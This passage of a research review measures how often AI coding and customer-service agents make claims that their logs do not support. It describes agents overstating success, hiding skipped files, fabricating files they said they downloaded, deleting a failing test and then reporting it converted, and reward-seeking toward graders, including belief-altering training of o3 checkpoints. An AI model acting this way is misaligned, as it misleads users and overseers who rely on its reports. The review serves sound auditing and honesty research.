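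A log is much more complete than a registry entry but may still have gaps. Agents sometimes hand part of a job to helper agents, whose actions may be stored in separate records. Smyth and colleagues had to merge these records before deciding which files an agent had read. An auditor who overlooked the helpers' records would wrongly conclude that the agent had skipped files that a helper had opened.

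The user's request is a much weaker reference than a trial protocol. Investigators write a protocol for colleagues, ethics committees and regulators, while a user may type one sentence and expect the agent to work out the rest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Some users left the task vague and delegated decisions to the agent, and others changed their goal partway through. The agents rarely asked for clarification.

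Vague requests make it hard to decide what counts as undone. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with some of the information removed. When the request omitted the constraints, agents completed about as many tasks as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the omitted constraints. An auditor with the full list of constraints could mark all those runs as failures, although the agents had no way of knowing the rules. It is fairer to count work as undone only if the user explicitly asked for it, and to list reasonable but unstated expectations separately.

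When the request left out the goal itself or stated it vaguely, completion dropped by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents paused to ask for the missing information. Auditors need a separate category for these questions, since asking the user for information is different from misreporting incomplete work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing servers and software, distinguishes requests for clarification from refusals, postponements and empty replies. It also found that agents often acted on the wrong target when the instruction was ambiguous. Such an agent may still describe its actions accurately, so its report would pass the audit even though the user wanted something else.

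Agents seldom register a plan that an auditor could check against their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a stated plan and compare it with the log in only 2,646 of 5,851 sessions. In 535 sessions the agent stated its plan twice, once in a task list and once in prose, and the two versions overlapped little (an average F1 of 0.275).

Abandoning a plan also matters less for an agent than for a trial. Investigators who switch outcomes after seeing the data increase the chance of a false positive. An agent that planned to edit one file but edits another has usually just learned where the fault was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between how far an agent strayed from its plan and whether the developer later changed or removed its code. One exception is an agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes and reports only the last run, which is selective reporting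 in the clinical sense. An auditor can catch this by counting the test runs in the log.

Finally, a log can show that a command ran without showing that it had the intended effect. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a user's program failed because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. It had made the edits, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

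Claims about results made up 32% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, and they are the hardest to confirm from a list of actions. Some effects can't be seen from the outside either. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot that they had built and that nine colleagues used for about a month. Lita described itself as changing and growing through its conversations. The software was supposed to build up this change by matching new observations with old ones, but it never found a match because it split text into words at the spaces, and the Japanese entries had none. The auditors discovered this only by reading the program and the record of everything it had written to memory.

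Auditors therefore need to check the final state promptly, as well as the log. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original working environments from their transcripts, and 56 of the 395 problem claims they collected remained unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work. Copying the affected files and running the tests again when the agent delivers its report would settle many such claims. Auditors should not, however, demand a separate check for every ordinary consequence of a command. In another session, an agent ran a standard installation command and reported that it had created a particular file. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, even though the agent never looked for the file, because the file had not existed before, the command normally creates it, and the installation succeeded.

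## How often do agents claim work or results that their logs do not support?

Yang and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of 435 randomly sampled reports from real coding sessions, or 37%. Figures in other studies range from 3% to 76%, largely because the studies count different things.

### A random sample of coding reports

The sample comes from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions described earlier. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, count 5,785 sessions in it, from 198 public repositories, dated January to April 2026. Anthropic's Claude models account for about 95% of the responses.

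Yang and colleagues compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool results. In one session, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. But its saved code loaded more only when the user pressed a button.

Of the 435 reports, 62 had one unsupported claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues don't state a rate per claim, but the precision and recall of their automated detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 decidable claims (21%) were unsupported. Reports with one or two unsupported claims can account for at most 148 of these, so most must come from the 57 reports with three or more.

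The sample size gives the 37% figure a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues do not offer it as an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because they took only one report per session. The figure may also be too low. Reports whose only doubtful claims were undecidable were counted in the total as unaffected, and some of the worst failures could be missing from SWE-chat because abandoned sessions may have left no public log.

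The 37% includes both trivial and serious errors. One agent miscounted files when comparing directories, but the comparison was still usable. A false claim that a fix is in place is more serious, because a developer who relies on it may release broken software.

### What users notice

Tang and colleagues looked for misreporting that users had objected to. They combined SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions saved by another logging tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model searched these for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected, and a second pass discarded almost half of what it found, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

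Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the developer immediately said it didn't. Even if each of these episodes came from a different session, they would cover only 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session and found unsupported claims in 37% of those reports. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that many unsupported claims go unchallenged.

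Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message they wrote, while the share of objections that concerned inaccurate reports rose. That share could have risen because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster, so the rise doesn't show that agents misreported more. A shift toward command-line sessions may also have contributed, since inaccurate reports made up 27% of the episodes in those sessions and 20% in sessions inside a code editor. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

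#### What the unsupported claims were about

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these episodes to find out what kinds of false or unsupported claims agents make. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the problem or corrected itself. They sorted the 339 claims they could classify into four categories and eleven subtypes.

| Category | Subtype | Claims |
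|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success: 235 (69.3%)** | Work called complete when a required part was missing | 110 |
| | Promised behaviour absent under some condition | 71 |
| | An intermediate step treated as proof that the whole thing works | 56 |
| **Misreported observations: 45 (13.3%)** | Check result misread or overstated | 21 |
| | Actions misdescribed | 13 |
| | Wrong quantity | 11 |
| **Faulty explanations: 42 (12.4%)** | Unproven cause stated as fact | 25 |
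| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 |
| **Misattributed evidence: 28 (8.3%)** | Work credited to the wrong object | 13 |
| | Work credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

Agents seldom invented actions. Of the 339 claims, 13 (4%) misdescribed what the agent had done, and some of those got only the timing or the effect wrong. Much more often, the agent had done real work but claimed more than that work supported.

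In one session, a user wanted changes added to an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which passed, pushed the result to the project's server and reported "Done." But the pull request took its changes from a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts. An auditor who checked only that the tests had passed and the push had succeeded would have accepted the report.

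In another session, a plugin was making a program hang at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging. It hung again when the user tried it. The agent had run the test, but the test did not include the part that was failing.

Agents can also misread the result of a check that covered the right thing. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and kept only the line of output saying that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

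These percentages describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user who starts a program and sees it hang will probably complain, but may never learn that the agent's explanation of the fault was wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69% of all unsupported claims.

### Reports on failed tasks

Advani asked how often agents report success when they fail a task. The largest set of runs comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Software checks whether the company's records end up in the correct state, so an agent cannot pass just by claiming success.

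| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In a typical false success, an airline agent told a customer that their booking had been changed and $686 refunded, but the database contained neither change.

Advani sorted the agents' closing messages by searching for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". When he checked 200 labels by hand, he agreed with 91.5%. About a fifth of the failures had closing messages that matched both kinds of phrase or neither. He did not count these as false successes, though some may have been.

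In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to expose. This might explain the 3%, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from the rest in other ways.

The rate of false successes varied widely across the eight models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes it used that reasoning to explain why its actions should have worked instead of checking whether they had. Newer models have replaced all eight.

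Advani's highest rate, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in personal apps for things like payments, shopping and music. Agents recorded a final status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them that status was "success".

This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. Advani left out the two agent designs that always recorded "success", as well as 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Including those runs would have lowered the rate, since the agents had made no false claim. The rate was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had usually taken fewer steps than those that admitted failure.

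### Reports that admit failure

Most of these studies look for exaggerated success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also checked reports in which agents admitted falling short. Coding agents were asked to build new agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, or to improve the scores of existing ones. The coding agents could submit several versions and received feedback on a few example cases. The researchers then compared each coding agent's final report with its log, its files and the feedback it had seen, using AI assistance for the first pass.

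| | Reports asserting completion | Reports admitting partial completion or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 21 |
| Contradicted by the records | 9 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over all 61 reports, there would have been less than a 2% chance that all nine fell among the 40 that claimed completion. An admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that its records could contradict. The sample is also small, and even if 13% of admissions of failure were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 21.

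In four of the nine reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that all citations resolved. In the feedback one round earlier, both example cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

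The count of nine is also strict. Wang and colleagues did not count a builder merely because its agent later failed on hidden test cases that the builder had never seen. The newly built agents averaged 11 points out of 100 on those cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. The total would have been much higher if the researchers had counted every claim of completion that the hidden tests refuted.

In a further set of tasks, builders added features to existing agents and delivered 33 modified agents. Thirteen of these reported at least one result that their own records contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but its records showed that it had never applied the change.

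### Developers' own tests

AI companies test their models for false reports before release and publish some of the results in system cards, which are documents on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed tasks, but the card's summary gives no rate. The summary also states that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

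Anthropic's June 2026 card does include rates, according to a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. If this large improvement carries over to everyday use, Yang and colleagues' 37% may already be out of date, since their sessions ended in April. But a model may report more accurately on an obviously failed session than on work it has just finished and judged correct.

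OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover several kinds of behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether false claims of success fell by the same amount.

Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests. The companies choose what to measure and have an interest in the result, as do investigators who report on their own trials.

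### Incidents of deliberate concealment

These rates don't measure how often agents mislead users on purpose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions. In 25 of them, METR found signs of both deception and overreach (knowingly exceeding the task). In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

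The collection can't show how often agents make unsupported claims. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, and chose 18 of them because they seemed interesting. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic may appear often because it publishes a lot, rather than because its models misbehave more.

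No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs in any of the 44 incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This supports using logs as a reference record, though less strongly than it appears to, because an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

### Why the rates differ

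| Study | Rate | Out of | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37% | Randomly sampled reports | Researchers checked the records |
| Yang and colleagues | 21% | Decidable claims in those reports | Researchers checked the records |
| Tang and colleagues | 23% | Episodes in which users objected | Users complained |
| Advani, airline and retail | 45–47% | Failed runs | Software checked the final state |
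| Advani, telecom | 3% | Failed runs | Software checked the final state |
| Advani, AppWorld | 76% | Failed runs with a recorded status | Software checked the final state |
| Wang and colleagues | 15% | Final reports | Researchers checked the records |

The choice of denominator affects the rate most, as it did in the invented batch of sessions. Tang and colleagues' 23% is a share of complaints, so it would rise if agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

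The measured rate also depends on who looks for errors. Users find only the errors that affect them, and only if they try out the result. Software that checks the final state can't verify the agent's account of how it got there. Researchers with the full log can check both the result and the account, but they have to decide how much evidence a claim needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's final hand coding, which had no category for partly supported claims, gave a rate three times as high as Yang and colleagues' 21%.

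The tasks and models also differ. A customer-service agent makes one main claim, that it solved the customer's problem, while a coding agent may make a dozen claims in one report. Nearly all of these figures also leave out requested work that an agent skipped without saying so, which Smyth and colleagues measured separately.

The 37% figure is the most relevant to someone using a coding agent, because it comes from ordinary sessions and doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem. Advani's rates are more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent on a task it often fails, though current models may do better.

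### Do agents' errors favour the agent?

The 37% is close to the share of published trials with a changed primary outcome, but the similarity is a coincidence. The two figures measure different things, because an article can depart from its plan without containing a false statement.

The direction of the errors is easier to compare: in both clinical trials and agents' reports, they mostly make the work look better than it was. The misleading articles on antidepressant trials made the drugs look better than the regulator had judged them. In agents' reports, overstated success was by far the largest category of error that users noticed, and in all nine of the contradicted reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent claimed that the work was complete.

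Some of the evidence on agents could hardly have shown them understating their work. A false success favours the agent by definition, and Advani did not look for agents that completed a task but reported failure. Users also have little reason to complain when an agent has done more than it said. The *AgentSWE* audit is more informative because it also covered pessimistic reports, and it found none that the records contradicted.

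Not every error favoured the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although it had recorded scores of 36 and 22 points for one of them in its own notes. Understating a score suggests carelessness. The same report also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had done worse than before, which looks like selective reporting.

Investigators have careers and products to protect. For agents, Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and answers that sound complete more than accurate reports, because accuracy is harder to measure. They cannot test this with their data, which contain no information about how developers trained the models.

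## How often do agents fail to say that work was left undone?

An agent that skips part of a job without mentioning it may never make a false statement, so most of the rates in the previous section would not include such cases. Smyth and colleagues built a set of tests, OverclaimBench, to measure the problem directly. The agent skipped at least one of the files it was supposed to review in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In those 774 runs, it falsely claimed a complete review 409 times (52.8%) and did not disclose the gap 213 times (27.5%), so its report was misleading in 622 runs (80.4%).

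### Five file reviews

In each task, an agent had to work through a collection of files and write a short brief. The researchers had planted defects in the files for the agents to find.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
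| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The agents had working tools and could have finished. For the eight commercial models, the largest collection filled at most 76% of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

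Under the lenient rule described earlier, an agent could get credit for a file after seeing one line of it. Of the runs that got credit for every file, 17.8% had read fewer than half the lines.

In one of the worst runs, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that its reading was incomplete. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

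| Model | Runs | Incomplete | False claim of a complete review | Gap undisclosed | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
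| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |

Grok-4.6 made false claims in 10% of its incomplete runs, so it would have ranked best by a wide margin if the researchers had counted only those claims. It usually misled by not saying that work was left undone. Opus 5, by contrast, claimed a complete review whenever it misled.

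Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

#### What the planted defects show

The defects were serious ones, such as a service that stored full card numbers and a backup job that reported success while failing. Before the tests, Smyth and colleagues checked that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect, and would stop reporting it once they had fixed it.

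| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that saw part of every file. The main reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. The false claim took away the user's reason to check the work, but it did not cause the agent to miss defects.

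The agents that disclosed their gaps missed the most defects, so an honest report does not mean the review was thorough. Many of the runs with disclosed gaps came from the proof task, where defects were harder to find. Because the mix of tasks differs between the rows, the 1.8 figure is only a rough guide.

When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step in a corrected form and approved it. Some of these reports stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had opened the right file would have found nothing wrong.

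#### Delegating the reading

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of helper agents.

| | Helpers prohibited | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files seen | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
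| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was even less likely to disclose it, possibly because the main agent doesn't know which files its helpers skipped. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic warns in its Opus 5 documentation that the model can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

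#### How far the results generalise

The 67.9% and 80.4% are not estimates for everyday use. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks largely by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. There are only five tasks, and several of the models' developers have since released newer models. But in real coding sessions, the most common problem Yang and colleagues found was that agents called work complete when a required part was missing.

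Whether a short brief requires reading every file is also debatable, because an experienced engineer might search for the risky parts and skip the rest. Someone who thinks it doesn't can dismiss the undisclosed gaps, but not the false claims, which occurred in more than half of the incomplete runs.

A language model sorted the reports into these categories. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, which changed the main rates by less than one percentage point. This shows that the model's judgments are consistent, but it doesn't establish whether they are correct.

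### Agents that stop early

Other tests also suggest that agents often stop because they choose to. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gave agents long tasks to do on behalf of simulated patients, with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 reached the limit. The agents had nearly always done some of the work first. Reviewers found 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, but 233 of them (32%) came from runs that had not achieved every required result.

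This 32% is the chance that a claim of completion is wrong, which matters to a user who has just received one. The 80.4% in OverclaimBench is instead the chance that an incomplete review comes with a misleading report.

An agent's statement that it has searched enough may be weak evidence that it has. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped in simulated stores that steered them towards worse products. They often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. In a harder version with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page in all 50 of its failed runs and bought an acceptable product rather than the best one.

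Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied the same problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web. They collected 215 questions whose answer had to meet at least three separate conditions. For each condition, a language model tracked whether the search results supported the agent's answer and whether the agent believed that they did. Comparing the two revealed four patterns:

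- bare assertion: the agent states that its answer meets a condition, but has found no evidence for it;
- overlooked refutation: the agent has found evidence against its answer and doesn't act on it;
- stagnation: the agent repeats similar searches without learning anything new, then answers anyway;
- premature exit: the agent answers without ever considering one of the conditions.

Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent that Ko and colleagues tested without extra help, left at least one condition unsupported in 52% of its answers. The worst agent did so in 95%. Tongyi exited prematurely in 33% of its runs, and the smaller version of another agent, Search-o1, did so in 61%.

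These figures measure unfinished checking, which is not quite the same as misreporting. They would include an agent that admitted it could not confirm a condition, and one that already knew the fact from its training. For Tongyi, 19% of all answers were correct but not fully supported, so a user who checked only whether those answers were right would not learn that the agent had skipped part of the checking.

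Ko and colleagues also gave agents a running checklist of which conditions the evidence supported. For one agent, the checklist cut the share of answers with an unsupported condition from 76% to 50% and raised accuracy from 39% to 51%. For Tongyi, the share barely changed, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Losing track of the conditions therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the early stopping.

### When the task is impossible

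Agents in OverclaimBench could have finished the work, but in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the work impossible and checked whether agents admitted it. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacle. They counted an agent as honest if it reported the problem or disclosed where its answer really came from.

| Obstacle | Dishonest response | Average | Range across models |
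|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is disabled | Doesn't report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Doesn't report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
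| The file to download does not exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves and claimed to have downloaded it. They did this in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of the tasks where the file did not exist. The fabricated files included medical records and policy reports. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it labelled such a file as synthetic, even if the label was only inside the file.

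Many of the task instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report that a file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported problems fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same models to report problems and not to guess cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. Both changes helped, but the agents still left many problems unreported.

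The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence is more encouraging. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of the variation depended on whether the tool's response explicitly signalled the failure, and when it did, the agents reported it honestly. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study also returned error messages, but agents often concealed the problem. Newer models, clearer signals and looser formats could all explain the difference.

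### Which omissions matter?

Every useful report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much, using 5,115 real coding sessions. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log and calculated:

Omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

On average, reports left out 90.6% of the actions. A language model given only the report did poorly at reconstructing the kinds of action in the log, with an average F1 of 0.20.

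Much of the 9.4% follows from the counting rule, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. If a report makes four claims about a session with 59 actions, which are the medians, omission cannot be lower than 1 − 4/59, or 93%, however good the report is. The rule credits a sentence like "I renamed the function in all twelve files" with one action, although it accurately describes twelve. Omission was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A high omission score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has concealed anything.

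#### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned rather than what it did. They reduced the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the report (*R*) to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and executing. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come between them. |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan.

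- Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|
- Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log. Here is an invented session:

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report: "I updated the handler and ran the tests." | write, execute |

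The log contains the first two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5. Only one of the five logged actions matches a claim in the report (the claim about the update), so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

In the real sessions, the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair scores rose the further agents departed from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), and when agents had departed furthest, their reports were usually closer to the plan.

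Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the log also contains everything the report shares with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|, so its maximum rises as the agent departs further from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the sequences, but that doesn't remove this limit. A positive score also doesn't prove that a report is false, because an agent may do steps out of order and then describe them in the planned order. The result is a good reason to check the log when an agent has departed from its plan, but it is weaker evidence that agents misreport what they did.

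#### Material omissions

A better test of an omission is whether knowing the missing fact would change what the user does next. It might, for example, if the agent skipped a file, never ran the tests, used a different source or deleted something.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests, failed to convert one and deleted it. The agent then reported that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning just before the report mentioned the deleted test, so it had the information needed to disclose the problem.

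Disclosing such facts doesn't have to make reports much longer. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured what a supervisor could learn from agents' reports. They used a language model to write 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 coding tasks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while the same model answered 52.0% correctly when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The questions were written from the full record, which favors the model that read it, and many concerned details that few users need. But the gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two other models both rated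 as relevant to supervising the work.

In one task, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed a risk in its repair. With certain user settings, someone who changed their password and then visited the site from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The reports did not explain this risk. A developer who knew about it would probably want to test for it before release.

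Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports mentioned the subject without enough detail in 55% to 59% of cases and did not mention it at all in 34% to 42%. Adding a bare mention made no measurable difference to how many questions a reader could answer, while adding the relevant evidence raised the score by 19 points. A line such as "some edge cases remain" therefore does little to inform the user.

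The shortness of the reports explains only part of the gap. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same length, and the share of questions readers answered correctly rose by about 8 percentage points. The original reports could therefore have told the user more without being longer, but a large gap remained after the rewriting.

### What the reader cannot see

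Readers of clinical trial reports face the same problem. The article on ERASE, the trial of treatments for leg pain, omitted outcomes that readers could discover only by comparing the article with the protocol.

Auditors can identify outcomes missing from a trial article by comparing it with the trial's plan, but comparing an agent's report with the original request often doesn't show what work was left undone. If a security review doesn't mention a file, the agent may have read it and found nothing wrong, or may never have opened it. The auditor needs the log to find out which happened. If the agent skipped the file, the auditor can then check it for defects, whereas trial auditors usually can't look up the result of an omitted outcome.

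Asking investigators or agents what they left out may not reveal it. Most of the investigators who answered Chan and colleagues' survey wrongly denied having unreported outcomes. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study answered 93.6% of the questions about their own work correctly, but those questions were specific, based on the record, and asked during the work itself, whereas Chan's team asked an open question years after the trials. A user who hasn't seen the log would not know to ask, for example, what happens when someone changes their password and then visits the site from another device.

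## What makes agents' reports more accurate?

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another language model. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this process could produce misleading reports. Graders may reward work that merely looks finished, or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it claims to have done. They tested neither explanation, and each needs a different remedy.

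### Graders that reward apparent success

A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish a complete review from a convincing but false claim that the review was complete. If it also gives lower scores to reports that admit a gap, training will discourage agents from admitting gaps. The problem should be worst on difficult tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than falsely claiming to have done it. METR has found that models cheat most on its hardest tasks, which fits this explanation.

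OpenAI has given a similar explanation for why o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* quotes OpenAI acknowledging, when it launched GPT-5, that models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". OpenAI, unlike outsiders, knows how it graded o3, so its explanation carries some weight, but it is a diagnosis made after the fact.

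There is also experimental evidence. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what versions of o3 believed about their grader and watched whether their honesty changed too. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One came from early in o3's reinforcement learning and one from late in it, and neither had received safety training. The experiment had three steps:

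1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one collection, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on each collection.
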